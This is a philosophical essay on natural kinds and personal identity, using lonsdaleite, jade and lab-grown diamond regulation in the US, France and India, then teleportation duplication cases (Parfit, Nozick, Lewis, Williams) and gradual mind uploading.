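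Structure can also be more complicated than the standard examples suggest. Putnam later pointed out that water isn't just H2O, since it always contains larger groupings such as H4O2 and H6O3. He asked whether a bowl full of H4O2 would be a bowl of water. Lonsdaleite raises a similar question about diamond, because its atoms are the same and form the same number of bonds, but they are arranged in a different pattern.

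### Discovery or decision

Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), argues that scientists often find that a word's earlier use left a case open and then decide the case, instead of discovering what the word applied to all along. On his view, biologists made "Whales are mammals, not fish" true by giving the words more exact meanings. They didn't find out that it had always been true. The decision isn't arbitrary, since biologists couldn't rightly have decided that whales were rodents, but more than one answer would have fitted the facts and the word's past use.

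One of LaPorte's most detailed examples is jade. Putnam believed that Chinese speakers had always used their word for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. LaPorte gives a different history, which Neil Levy (2004) reports in a review that shares the book's title. Chinese craftsmen worked with nephrite alone for thousands of years, and knew it so well that when they came across jadeite, they immediately recognized it as a different mineral. After a period of debate and uncertainty, they called it jade anyway. Europeans discovered the chemical difference later. According to *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, an article on the jade trade, the French chemist Alexis Damour analyzed nephrite in 1846 and named jadeite in 1863, after finding that it was chemically different.

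This is close to a real Twin Earth. The craftsmen had a word for one mineral and then came across another that looked like it but had a different structure. If Putnam's verdict about XYZ were the only correct one, they should have refused to call the new stone jade. LaPorte thinks they could have refused, but were not wrong to call it jade.

He adds two gems to show that sharing a structure isn't enough either. People once used "topaz" only for yellow stones, then extended it to blue ones with basically the same structure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, although stones of other colors have the same structure. Nothing about the crystals required people to treat the two words differently.

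Levy isn't convinced by the jade example. People sometimes call koalas bears, and this doesn't show that koalas are bears or that "bear" doesn't name a natural kind. If the Chinese continued to distinguish jadeite from nephrite, their use of one word for both may not show that both are jade or that "jade" doesn't name a natural kind. Similarly, "hexagonal diamond" may be only a convenient label.

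But someone who calls a koala a bear will usually take it back when a zoologist objects, while a dealer who sells jadeite as jade won't, and has no reason to. This suggests that jadeite is jade now. It doesn't show, as LaPorte needs it to, that jadeite was neither jade nor not jade before the craftsmen decided. A follower of Kripke could say that the old word referred only to nephrite and that the craftsmen changed its meaning. To answer this, LaPorte would have to show that the word's old use didn't already favor structure over appearance and feel. The craftsmen's long uncertainty is some evidence for him, but people can also be uncertain about questions that have answers.

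John Dupré, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accepts much of LaPorte's history but doubts that concepts tend to become more precise over time, or that it would be good if they did. He sees no benefit in persuading people that birds are dinosaurs, because most people who distinguish kinds of animals aren't interested in evolutionary history. If he is right, a decision by mineralogists about lonsdaleite needn't settle what someone buying an engagement ring means by "diamond".

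### The order of discovery

Unlike LaPorte's craftsmen, the people in an example that the philosopher Mark Wilson first published in 1982 don't know that they have something to decide. Chauncey Maher uses the example in *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* to explain why it may be indeterminate whether plants are conscious.

A tribe of Druids has lived for centuries on a remote island, speaking an old form of English and knowing nothing of aircraft. When a B-29 bomber flies over, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count airplanes as birds. In the other version of the story, the bomber crashes unseen in the jungle. The Druids later find the crew living in the wreck, which they call a great silver house, and they never think of airplanes as birds. Both groups used "bird" in the same way before the plane arrived, and both believe they are still using it that way. The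 only difference is whether they first saw the plane in the air or on the ground.

Diamond could easily have had a different history of this kind. Researchers first reported lonsdaleite as tiny crystals in a meteorite, when they could already examine its structure with X-rays, and they gave it a separate mineral name. If large hexagonal crystals had instead turned up beside cubic ones in Indian river gravels two thousand years ago, jewelers would probably have sold both as diamonds, and the first crystallographer to examine them would have reported that diamond comes in two forms. Probably nothing in the earlier use of the word would have made this report false.

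A defender of hidden structure can reply that one group of Druids has made a correctable mistake. Once the Druids who called the bomber a bird take it apart and find an engine where they expected a heart, they ought by their own standards to stop calling it a bird, just as people stopped calling white topaz "diamond". This is a good reply wherever more knowledge would bring the two groups into agreement. It may well work for birds, since the Druids presumably already cared that birds hatch from eggs and have young.

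It works less well for lonsdaleite, because the two groups of jewelers could agree about the position of every atom and still disagree about whether "diamond" covers both ways of stacking the layers. The defender could say that the word means something slightly different in each history, so both groups are right. But this leaves open what the word meant before anyone found a hexagonal crystal, when the two groups used it in exactly the same way.

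## Real and synthetic: how law and ordinary speakers classify made substances

Manufactured diamond is a better test than large hexagonal crystals from an Indian river, because the case actually arose. Nobody knows what jewelers would have called the crystals, but since the 1950s chemists, jewelers, regulators and shoppers have had to decide whether a diamond can be made in a machine, and they have not all agreed.

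### From one press to a market

General Electric set up a team in Schenectady, New York, in 1950 to make diamonds. The blog Conversable Economist reprints Javid Lakha's account of how the team succeeded. On December 16, 1954, the chemist Howard Tracy Hall put two small diamonds into a graphite tube as seed crystals, along with iron sulfide. He squeezed the tube to about 100,000 times atmospheric pressure and heated it to 1,600°C for 38 minutes. When he broke the tube open, he saw light flashing from dozens of tiny triangular faces. The company repeated the result twenty times in two weeks and announced it in February 1955.

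A Swedish firm, ASEA, had made crystals about a tenth of a millimeter across in 1953. But in *Diamonds in the Rough*, a cultural history of artificial gems, Pyne (2020) counts General Electric's diamonds as the first because other people could repeat the method. Any source of carbon would work, and she describes how Hall's colleague Robert Wentorf bought a jar of crunchy peanut butter a year later and turned some of it into diamond.

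Industrial buyers, who wanted grit and drill bits, accepted synthetic diamond quickly, but jewelers did not. In April 1955 William Preston, a former president of the American Gem Society, compared it to "a man catching a trout out of a hatchery pond". He said the stones looked much the same but were not the real thing.

His comparison is better than he may have intended, because a hatchery trout has the ancestry and anatomy of a trout, and any zoologist would call it one. An angler who feels cheated by the hatchery pond wanted a wild fish, but he can still agree that he caught a trout.

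Large, clear stones took longer to develop than grit but eventually became cheap too. In 2018 De Beers, the company most closely associated with mined diamonds, began selling grown ones under the name Lightbox, at $200 for a quarter of a carat and $800 for a full carat. The Natural Diamond Council (2023), which represents the mining side, says the average price of a 1.5-carat grown stone fell by more than 74 percent between 2016 and 2023. The Council has an interest in making grown stones look like a poor investment, so its figure deserves some caution.

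### A diamond, but not a real one

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes guides that explain how it applies the law against deceptive advertising to jewelry. The older wording in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Definition and misuse of the word “diamond”* (2012), defined a diamond as "a natural mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric [cubic] system". The FTC's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) omitted "natural" and kept the rest of the definition.

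Rapaport's trade-press report *Lab-Grown Diamonds Are Diamonds, Says FTC* quotes the Federal Trade Commission's reasoning. When the Commission first used its definition of diamond in 1956, the only diamonds on the market came out of the ground. Laboratories had since learned to make stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties, so the Commission concluded, "Thus, they are diamonds." Diamond Foundry, a company that grows diamonds, had argued that coming from the soil is not a necessary attribute of diamond, and the Commission agreed.

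In 2018 the Commission may have changed a rule about what counts as a diamond, although the change sounds like a discovery about what the word had meant all along. General Electric had announced its synthetic diamonds the year before the Commission adopted the definition, so whoever drafted it could have read about them in the newspaper and might have included "natural" to exclude them. If "natural" was instead meant only to describe every diamond then on sale, the Commission corrected the description once it was no longer true of them all.

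The revision also kept an older restriction. Another section of the guides, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misuse of the words “real,” “genuine,” “natural,” “precious,” etc.* (2018), still makes it deceptive to call any artificially made product "real", "genuine" or "natural". So American sellers may advertise a grown stone as a diamond, but not as a real diamond.

Diamond Foundry ran into this problem within a year. In letters to several companies, FTC staff (2019) objected to Diamond Foundry's phrase "above-ground real diamonds" because it did not clearly tell buyers that the stones came from a laboratory. They also objected when another company advertised a bracelet simply as containing diamonds. That was true by the Commission's own definition, but the staff thought shoppers would probably take it to mean mined diamonds.

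Another part of the definition helps explain how a true statement can be deceptive. A seller may not call a stone with fewer than seventeen polished facets a "diamond" without adding a word like "rough" or giving the number of facets. Everyone accepts that an unpolished diamond is a diamond. The rule exists because people who see "diamond" in a jeweler's advertisement expect a cut stone. The staff's objection to the bracelet also rests on what buyers expect, but the expectation concerns origin.

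The FTC, however, defines some gems partly by their origin. Its guides define a pearl as something that forms inside a mollusk without any human cause, so a cultured pearl, which starts with a bead that a person puts into the mollusk, is not strictly a pearl. A seller may use "ruby" on its own only for a mined stone. In 1961 the Commission ruled against a company for calling the synthetic jewels in its watches rubies. Jewels in a watch serve as bearings, and synthetic ruby works perfectly well for this, but the Commission thought buyers were entitled to know that the jewels were synthetic.

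### France and India

French law uses the same chemistry but has a different rule about the word "diamond". According to JCK, an American jewelry magazine, a 2002 decree defines a "synthetic" stone as one whose properties and crystal structure essentially match those of the natural stone it copies, so glass doesn't qualify. But the decree reserves the unqualified word *diamant* for natural stones, and sellers must call grown ones *synthétique*. *Natural and Synthetic Diamonds*, by the diamond merchants Rubel & Ménasché, lists *vrai* ("real") and *de culture* ("cultured") among the words that French sellers of grown stones may not use.

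A producer asked the government to allow "created in the laboratory" instead of "synthetic", and officials consulted the trade in 2022. Nearly forty businesses and trade bodies replied, and most wanted to keep the decree. The economy ministry sided with them in October 2023. In March 2025 the deputy Olivia Grégoire, in *Révision de la terminologie des diamants synthétiques*, asked the government to reconsider, because customers might find "synthetic" demeaning and foreign competitors could say "laboratory-grown".

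The ministry refused in June 2025. It said the decree gives buyers useful and transparent information and protects them from confusion. It also argued that the rule covers all gems, so it could not treat diamonds differently from rubies or emeralds. (The American guides do treat them differently.) The ministry also questioned the proposed term, saying that manufacturers make these stones in energy-intensive industrial plants and not simply in "laboratories".

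India has more recently taken a similar approach. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 19469:2025* (2026), "diamond" without qualification may refer only to a natural diamond. According to Diamond World's *BIS Adopts IS 19469:2025 to Standardize Diamond Terminology*, the standard took effect in January 2026 and adapts an international one from 2015. The Bureau says it wants buyers to understand the nature and origin of what they are buying. The standard bans "lab diamond" as well as "fake diamond", although most English speakers would understand from the first phrase where the stone came from. The trade magazine Jeweller, in *India moves to protect natural diamonds; government mandate issued*, credits the standard to lobbying by the Indian jewelry industry.

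| Authority | "Diamond" alone | What the seller of a grown stone can write | Words ruled out for a grown stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FTC) | covers grown stones by definition, but may mislead buyers | "laboratory-grown", "laboratory-created" or something equally clear | "real", "genuine", "natural" |
| France | natural stones only | "synthétique" | "vrai", "de culture" |
| India | natural stones only | "laboratory-grown diamond" | "lab diamond", "natural" |

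The three authorities agree about what each stone is made of and where it came from. They also largely agree that a jeweler may not display a lab-grown stone labeled only "diamond", but they disagree about whether that label would be false or merely misleading.

Countries disagree more sharply about "synthetic". French sellers have to use the word, while the American FTC advises sellers not to use it to explain "cultured", because consumers take it to mean that a stone is fake. The FTC doesn't treat the word as always deceptive, but National Jeweler quotes it as saying that it would be deceptive for a marketer to use the word to imply that a competitor's grown diamond "is not an actual diamond". In India, by contrast, a company can get into trouble for calling a grown stone a diamond without qualification.

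The different rules in America, France and India show that competent institutions can extend a word in different ways while knowing the same facts, but not that the word's earlier meaning was indeterminate. A tax rule that classed whales as fish wouldn't show that about "fish" either. Someone who thinks the concept of a diamond already covered grown stones can say that the American definition is right and that France and India are only regulating advertisements, while someone who thinks it excluded them can say that the Americans changed it. The facts about the stones give no reason to prefer either account. The authorities aren't neutral investigators of language either, since companies with money at stake tried to influence the wording in all three countries.

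### What shoppers expect and what the word covers

Shoppers would provide better evidence about ordinary speakers, and the FTC relied on studies of how they understand advertisements. According to Rapaport, the FTC found that people who read "cultured diamond" often think the stone came from a mine, and that people who read "synthetic" think it is fake or artificial.

People expect the usual kind of thing when nobody mentions another kind. If a grocer advertises fresh eggs, customers expect hens' eggs, and some would feel misled if the box held duck eggs, though duck eggs are still eggs. For decades the usual diamond in a jeweler's window came from a mine, so customers who expect a mined stone may still count a grown one as a diamond. If grown stones became the usual kind, the expectation would presumably change, even if nobody had changed their mind about what a diamond is.

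The finding about "synthetic" is ambiguous too. One shopper may mistakenly think that a synthetic diamond is glass or cubic zirconia, and may call it a diamond once a chemist corrects her. Another may know that it is crystallized carbon and still say that it isn't a real diamond, because a machine made it. Both would tell a survey that "synthetic" means fake, but only the second disagrees with the FTC about how to classify the stone. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to give people all the facts before asking.

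Everyday talk about water suggests that some people would side with the second shopper. Philosophers often point out that we call seawater water, although it is about 3.5 percent salt, but don't call a cup of tea water, although tea contains a higher proportion of H2O. What we call a liquid seems to depend on its origin and use as well as its composition. But tea has its own name, while the terms for grown diamond, polite or rude, all contain the word "diamond", in France as well as America.

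The French phrase *diamant synthétique* doesn't settle whether the stone is a diamond. An adjective can describe a kind of the thing named, as in "rough diamond", or show that something isn't that thing, as in "toy gun", and *synthétique* could do either. The FTC treats a "laboratory-grown diamond" as a diamond but doesn't treat a "cultured pearl" as a pearl.

### What someone who wanted a real diamond had wanted

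For most of history, the obvious contrast to a real diamond was an imitation. According to Pyne, sellers in ancient Rome passed off so much colored glass as gemstones that Pliny the Elder recommended tests for catching them. One test relied on the fact that a real diamond scratches other minerals. A thousand years later, craftsmen still had handbooks for imitating gems. While people could only imitate diamond, "real, not imitation" and "natural, not made" described the same stones. Hall's crystals, which would have passed Pliny's test, were the first that many people could recognize as neither imitation nor natural.

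Suppose that in 1940 a woman called Clara told her fiancé she wanted a real diamond, and he saved for a year to buy one. The stone was crystallized carbon, very old, mined, scarce and expensive, and it showed that he was willing to make a sacrifice for her. Because the same stone had all these features, she never had to ask which of them she had wanted.

Scarcity and sacrifice were probably never part of her concept of diamond, even if they were part of why she wanted one. Diamonds became far more plentiful when miners found huge deposits in South Africa in the nineteenth century, but nobody thought the new stones were less genuinely diamonds than the old. Scarcity therefore affects what a diamond is worth, not whether something is one. The same goes for sacrifice, since an expensive emerald would have shown it just as well. In 2016 De Beers and other sellers ran a campaign with the slogan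 "Real Is Rare. Real Is A Diamond." It linked being real to being rare at a time when grown stones threatened the price and prestige of mined ones. The campaign is better evidence of what the sellers wanted people to think than of what people had thought before.

People who know the chemistry still distinguish diamonds by origin. When Lightbox opened, its head of marketing, who was selling grown diamonds and presumably knew what they consisted of, described a customer who did not want the "seriousness of a real diamond for everyday life". Yet few people would object to calling the tiny diamonds in meteorites real, although they didn't form in the Earth. This use of "real" seems to depend more on nobody having made the stone than on where it came from.

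The simplest explanation is that people have one concept of diamond, which depends on structure, and that many also prefer natural stones. On this view, a grown diamond is like Preston's trout. The rival explanation is that people have two concepts, which applied to almost all the same stones before 1954, and that "real diamond" can express either. The first explanation fits the FTC's definition and how chemists and toolmakers use the word. The second better explains why someone who isn't confused might say that a grown stone is a diamond in one way but not in another.

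This matters less for Clara than one might expect, because glass would have disappointed her on either explanation and the stone she got satisfied both. If someone had offered her a lab-grown diamond in 1940 and explained exactly what it was, she might have been immediately delighted or hurt, which would be some evidence of what she had wanted all along. But she might also have had to think about it, because she had never had to choose between a diamond's composition and its origin in a mine. In that case her answer would be a new preference, and the words "a real diamond" would not have settled which stone her fiancé should buy.

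With the newer vocabulary, her granddaughter can ask specifically for a natural diamond or a laboratory-grown one, much as people now distinguish biological from gestational mothers. But the new terms also have gaps. Hall used small diamonds as seeds, and a manufacturer could grow a thick new layer onto a mined crystal. The whole stone would be diamond by the American definition, but neither "natural" nor "laboratory-grown" would describe all of it, because part would have come from a mine and the rest from a factory.

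## Teleportation and duplication: when one person becomes two candidates

New words helped diamond buyers because a buyer can name the kind of stone she wants and accept any stone of that kind. They would help the wife at the spaceport less, because she wants one particular man. She could call the man from Mars her "replicated husband", but that wouldn't settle whether he is the man she wants. To decide that, she needs an account of what makes a later person the same as an earlier one.

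### Mind, body and organism

On psychological accounts, a later person is you if she inherits your mind in the right way. In the simplest version, a past person is you if you can remember her experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an old counterexample. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. The memory test implies that the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but that the old woman is not the student, which is impossible.

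The usual repair is to allow chains of psychological links. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, calls two parts of a life psychologically connected if direct links join them, such as the link between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the later act. They are psychologically continuous if an overlapping chain of such links joins them and each link is strong enough. The old woman is continuous with the student because she is connected to the lawyer, who is connected to the student. Most philosophers add that the links need the right kind of cause. Some insist that the same brain must carry the links, while others would accept any reliable cause, including a radio signal to Mars.

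On a bodily account, a later person is you if he has your body. On a biological account, he is you if he is the same living organism as you. The two accounts usually agree, but not always. Eric Olson, who defends the biological account, thinks an organism goes where its brainstem goes, because the brainstem controls the body's vital functions. On this view, Noonan (2003) points out in *Personal Identity*, surgeons who moved a whole brain to another head would move the organism too, and leave most of its body behind. If they moved only the cerebrum, the upper part that does most of the thinking, the organism would stay where it was.

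| Account | After a night's sleep | If surgeons move the cerebrum to another head | After the teleporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, any reliable cause | same person | goes with the cerebrum | same person |
| Psychological, carried by the brain | same person | goes with the cerebrum | someone else |
| Bodily | same person | stays with the old body | someone else |
| Biological | same person | stays with the old body | someone else |

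The accounts disagree about some real cases. Psychological accounts, for example, imply that none of us was ever a twelve-week fetus, because a fetus that young has no psychology for a later person to inherit. But all the accounts agree that a husband who comes home from work is the same man who left. The wife's experience of her marriage therefore fits all four rows of the table equally well, and she can't use it to choose among them at the spaceport.

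### One record, two receivers

Suppose the scanner on Earth destroys the traveler as usual, but two machines on Mars receive the record, one on the left of the arrivals hall and one on the right. Each builds a man. We can call them Lefty and Righty, the names the Stanford Encyclopedia uses in a surgical version of the case. We can set out the problem they raise as an argument.

1. If only the left-hand machine had worked, the traveler would have survived as Lefty.
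2. If only the right-hand machine had worked, the traveler would have survived as Righty.
3. Whether the traveler survives as a particular man cannot depend on whether some third person exists.
4. Lefty and Righty are two different men.
5. Identity is symmetric (if *a* is *b*, then *b* is *a*) and transitive (if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*).

Lefty's history is exactly what it would have been if the right-hand machine had failed. The only difference is that Righty exists, and a third party's existence is not supposed to affect whether the traveler is Lefty. So the traveler is Lefty. By the same reasoning, the traveler is Righty. Since identity is symmetric and transitive, it follows that Lefty is Righty. But they are two men, since one can sit while the other stands.

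In surveys about copying, many people say that the traveler is both, although De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubt that they really think of identity as intransitive. Parfit considered denying instead that Lefty and Righty are two people. They might be one person with two bodies and a divided mind, or together make up the traveler, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. He rejected both ideas.

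The argument also works with brains, so it applies even to someone who thinks teleporters simply kill people. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of the cerebrum to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. If a person goes with his cerebrum, he should also survive if surgeons destroy one hemisphere and move the other to a new head. But if they instead move each hemisphere to a different head, anyone who thinks we go where our cerebrums go must again account for two survivors.

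### Only the closest will do

Robert Nozick gave up the premise that third parties make no difference. In 1981 he proposed what is now called the closest continuer view (Slors 2004, *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*). Roughly, a later person is the traveler if he continues the traveler closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. If psychological continuity counts as close enough, Lefty would have been the traveler had he been the only candidate, but because Righty continues the traveler equally closely, neither of them is.

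Under a simpler rule, a person survives only if exactly one later person is psychologically continuous with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if copied mental states count as continuity, this rule implies that copying your whole brain state into another brain would kill you, even if nobody harmed your body. In the Branch-Line Case, where the scanner leaves the traveler's body in place, the man arguing with the attendant would be a new person who had existed for a few minutes. Nozick's ranking avoids this result. The man on Earth has the traveler's body as well as his mind, so he is the closer continuer and the man on Mars is somebody else.

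The ranking still produces odd results. Suppose Lefty steps out of his machine and wonders whether he is the man who got married on Earth. He can't settle this by examining himself, his memories or the machine that made him. He has to find out whether the other machine worked, because if a technician had destroyed the other machine in time, Lefty would have been the traveler.

Nozick's defenders can reply that many facts about a man depend on other people. He may become the last survivor of his regiment because someone dies on another continent. Slors argues that the closest continuer view is a metaphysical theory of this external sort, meant to solve a problem that internal theories can't. This makes the view coherent. But on this view, a traveler who learned that both machines would work would have a strong reason to bribe the technician to break one, and it is hard to believe that this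 would save his life.

### A relation that can hold twice

Parfit agreed that the traveler would be neither Lefty nor Righty, but he denied that this would be any loss. The traveler has the same psychological relation to each of them that he would have had if only that person's machine had worked. Parfit thought this relation would be about as good as ordinary survival, so the traveler has no reason to bribe anyone.

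The relation Parfit had in mind, called R, is psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause. If we replace "survives as" with "has relation R to" throughout the argument, the contradiction disappears. R can hold between the traveler and each of the two men without holding between the two men, since Lefty doesn't inherit the thoughts Righty has after the duplication. The premise about third parties is then true of what matters but false of identity.

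Parfit applied the same view to the Branch-Line Case. Because the lives of the dying man on Earth and the healthy man on Mars overlap, he accepted that they are two people. If one has a pain in his chest, the other doesn't feel it. But Parfit thought the dying man's prospect was not nearly as bad as ordinary death, because somebody with all his memories and intentions will go on to finish the book and look after his wife.

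Most people resist this, and Parfit states their objection himself: "How can ceasing to exist be as good as surviving?" He replies by asking what is missing. If the trip would have been fine with only one machine working, the traveler's relation to Lefty contained everything worth having, and Righty's arrival removes nothing from it. An opponent can answer that Lefty is no longer the traveler, but must then hold that a great good can vanish because of what happens on the other side of a hall. An opponent can also reject Parfit's premise that the trip would have been fine with one machine.

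David Lewis suggested that even if Parfit were right, the conclusion would be modest, because what matters would coincide with identity wherever the problem cases don't actually arise. Parfit replied that the two differ in ordinary lives too. The old man you will become is as fully you as the person who will wake up in your bed tomorrow, because identity doesn't come in degrees. But he will have fewer of your memories, plans and loves, so R connects you to him more weakly. Parfit thought this could make it reasonable to care less about him. Ordinary life therefore gives us experience of R varying in strength, but not of one person becoming two.

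### Two men all along

Lewis wanted to keep both Parfit's view that relation R matters and the common-sense view that identity matters. He thought of a person as a whole made up of brief stages. On his account, two people can share stages and then diverge, as two roads can run together for a few miles and then fork. Lefty and Righty both existed before the trip. They shared every stage up to the scanner, so both pressed the button in a single act.

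This lets Lewis keep all five premises. He instead rejects the argument's unstated assumption that "the traveler" names one man.

Parfit complained that Lewis counts an apparently ordinary man as two only because of what will happen to him later, which is like claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. He also argued that the view that relation R is what matters in survival still conflicts with the view that identity is. Suppose Lefty dies the day after the trip and Righty lives for forty years. On the morning of the trip, the stage they share has relation R to Righty's old age, so if R is what matters, Lefty has what matters in survival. But the old man will be Righty, so if identity is what matters, Lefty doesn't have it.

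Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that Lefty can't have wanted only his own survival. He and Righty shared one brain and one set of thoughts that morning, so neither could have a wish for himself alone. If they knew what was coming, the nearest they could get to the ordinary wish to survive was a plural wish, either weak ("Let at least one of us survive") or strong ("Let all of us survive"). Righty's long life satisfies the weak wish for both of them. Lewis thought the weak wish must be the important one, because Righty plainly gets what he wanted, and he wouldn't if he had wanted them both to live.

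Lewis tested this with a scenario from a Justin Leiber novel in which people regularly record their minds so that, after a fatal accident, someone can play the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. He argued that anyone who would find this insurance fairly satisfactory mainly has the weak wish. That seems right, but many people would not find it satisfactory. Lewis also conceded that if Lefty and Righty didn't know they were going to divide, their thought "Let me survive" could not come true, because it presupposed that there was only one of them. He concluded that they must also have had the weak wish, and that the rest of us have it without noticing. This is a clever defence, but it relies on a wish that is not quite the one people would have said they had.

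### Nobody arrives

The most direct response is to deny that the traveler would survive even if only one machine worked. On this view, the teleporter kills him and builds one or two accurate copies. In the Branch-Line Case, he is the man on Earth with the damaged heart, and he will not live on as the copy he speaks to over the intercom.

Bodily and biological accounts both imply this. They also avoid the problem in the two-hemisphere version, because they deny that a person goes with his cerebrum. But that denial makes a different case hard for them. Suppose surgeons put Brown's cerebrum into Robinson's empty head, and the patient wakes up remembering Brown's life and asking for Brown's wife. Nearly everyone's first reaction is that he is Brown, but on a biological account he is Robinson with a new organ and misleading memories. Noonan calls the first reaction the Transplant Intuition and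 thinks it stands until someone explains it away.

Defenders of the biological account generally admit that this is a problem for their view, but they think the alternatives are worse. A healthy human organism with a working brain is sitting in your chair, and it seems to be thinking. If you are not that organism, two thinkers are sitting there, and it is hard to see how you could tell which one you are. Defenders also try to weaken the intuition itself. Suppose a tumor will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a donor's, which would erase all your memories and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the argument that it isn't obvious the operation would end your existence. If so, it also isn't obvious that the donor would be the one who wakes up.

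This at least weakens the intuition. But organisms can divide too. A human embryo sometimes splits into identical twins. If either half could have developed alone, anyone who thinks the early embryo was already a human organism has to explain what happened to that organism.

### One operation, told twice

All these arguments rely on people's reactions to stories, and *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) showed how much those reactions depend on the way a story is told.

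In his story, two people, A and B, enter a machine that reads the information in each brain and puts it into the other. Afterwards the person with B's body has A's memories and character, and vice versa. The experimenter announces beforehand that he will give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and asks A and B to choose selfishly which gets which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body and the torture to the person with A's. If the experimenter does the opposite, the person with B's body will protest that he chose otherwise to avoid this. If A was hoping to escape his chronic anxiety, the person with B's body will report that he still has it. So A and B seem to have exchanged bodies, and A seems to have chosen wisely.

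In Williams's second story, someone who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow. You are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning, and then that you will have forgotten your whole life and will have false memories instead, as a madman might believe he was George IV. None of this comforts you. Finally he says the false memories will match the life of another living man, because he will copy them from that man's brain. Williams saw no reason for your fear to stop at any point. But this is what happens to A's body in the original story, where it seemed rational for A to pick that body for the torture.

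One difference is that the torturer keeps saying "you", which may beg the question. Another is that he never mentions that the other man will receive your memories. Williams asked why this omission should matter. If you were right to be afraid when the torturer was only going to copy the other man's mind into your head, it is strange to stop being afraid because he will also do something to the other man. This argument again uses the premise about third parties. A follower of Nozick can reply that the other man becomes a better candidate for being you once he has your memories. Williams thought lawyers should decide who owns much-altered property that way, but that it made no sense as advice about whom to be afraid for.

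He also objected to the suggestion that the case is undecidable. A can prepare himself for pain, or feel relieved that someone else will have it, but he can't expect something in between, because the torture won't be partial. Noonan replies that people needn't have a fitting emotion for every possible situation. If it is indeterminate whether A will suffer, then "A" has at least two candidates for its reference, one who will suffer and one who won't. They share all their present thoughts, so there is no single answer to what A ought to feel. Noonan grants that this is a very unnatural way to think about oneself.

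Williams leaned cautiously toward fear. The exchange of bodies looks convincing partly because the experimenter stopped at the neatest point. If he had left B as he was, or produced two people with A's memories, nobody would know how to describe the result. The protests in the first telling are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a technician could produce them by giving a man suitable invented memories.

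Parfit answered Quine by pointing out that most readers react strongly to such cases. Williams's readers also react strongly, but they react in opposite ways to the same operation depending on how he describes it. One of the descriptions may be misleading, but until somebody shows which, a strong reaction is poor evidence that the concept of a person already covers the case.

### Loving one man when there are two

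Suppose the wife goes to the spaceport and finds both Lefty and Righty waiting. Each of them remembers the wedding, loves her and knows what she is afraid of. If she cared only about bodily continuity, she would already know that neither is her husband. But any number of men could have the relations to her that survive copying, and a third machine would have produced a third man who had them all. Her love developed in conditions where only one person ever had those relations to her.

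Parfit's argument helps the traveler's wife less than it helps the traveler. It concerns what a person should want for his own future, and the traveler might get all of that from having two successors. It doesn't follow that his wife gets all she wanted from having two husbands. Both men can remember the honeymoon equally well, but she promised to forsake all others, and she can't keep that promise to both Lefty and Righty. If she draws lots, the loser will have exactly as good a claim as the winner. If she restates her love as a wish for men who have relation R to the man she married, it starts to resemble a taste for diamonds, because having more such men would be better than having one.

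Lewis's distinction fits her better. Before the trip she hoped her husband would come home, and that hope presupposed one husband. The weak version of the hope, that at least one man continuous with him would come home, has come true. Lewis would probably say she had the weak hope all along. She may have, but no evidence from her marriage could show it, just as Clara's wish for a real diamond in 1940 could not show whether she cared about structure or origin.

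Suppose Righty dies of a fever within the week. The wife still has Lefty, just as she would have if the right-hand machine had never worked, and in that case she would have had nobody to mourn. But a man who remembered marrying her has died, and she may well grieve for him as a husband even with Lefty beside her.

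## Mind uploading and gradual replacement

Chalmers imagined replacing the brain of a man named Dave one percent at a time. Suppose Dave is married and has each replacement done at a clinic, once a month, coming home the same day. After a hundred visits he has a silicon brain. His wife never has to choose between two men, as the wife at the spaceport did, and there is no evening on which she could say that her husband had gone and someone else had come home.

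She might still wonder whether the man across the table has any experiences, whether he is Dave, and, if he isn't, whether Dave has still got what he would have wanted from surviving. These questions can have different answers. The man might be fully conscious but only a copy of Dave, and Parfit thought a copy could give a person nearly everything that matters in survival. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Eric Olson asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it can't move us into a computer.

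Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological deny that a silicon brain could be conscious. Functionalists think the right causal organization is enough, whatever the material, and Chalmers thinks they are closer to the truth. The arguments about identity mostly assume that a silicon brain could be conscious and that we have the technology to make one, which we don't.

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simplified simulation based on it predicted some of the fly's feeding responses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and over a million times the volume of that mouse sample, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't specify how each neuron behaves. Gradual replacement looks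 no easier. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that completing it in a hundred days would require replacing 10,000 neurons a second. Dave's hundred months would still require more than 300 a second.

### One percent a month

Chalmers argues that Dave survives as follows.

1. Each month, the man who leaves the clinic is the same person as the man who went in.
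2. If that is true every month, then the man who leaves after the hundredth visit is Dave.
3. So the man with the silicon brain is Dave.

The second step relies only on the transitivity of identity, so the argument depends mostly on the first. It is hard to believe that changing one percent of a brain replaces one person with another. Anyone who does believe it can be asked about half a percent, and eventually about a single neuron. But if losing one neuron could end a person's existence, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us all the time without our noticing.

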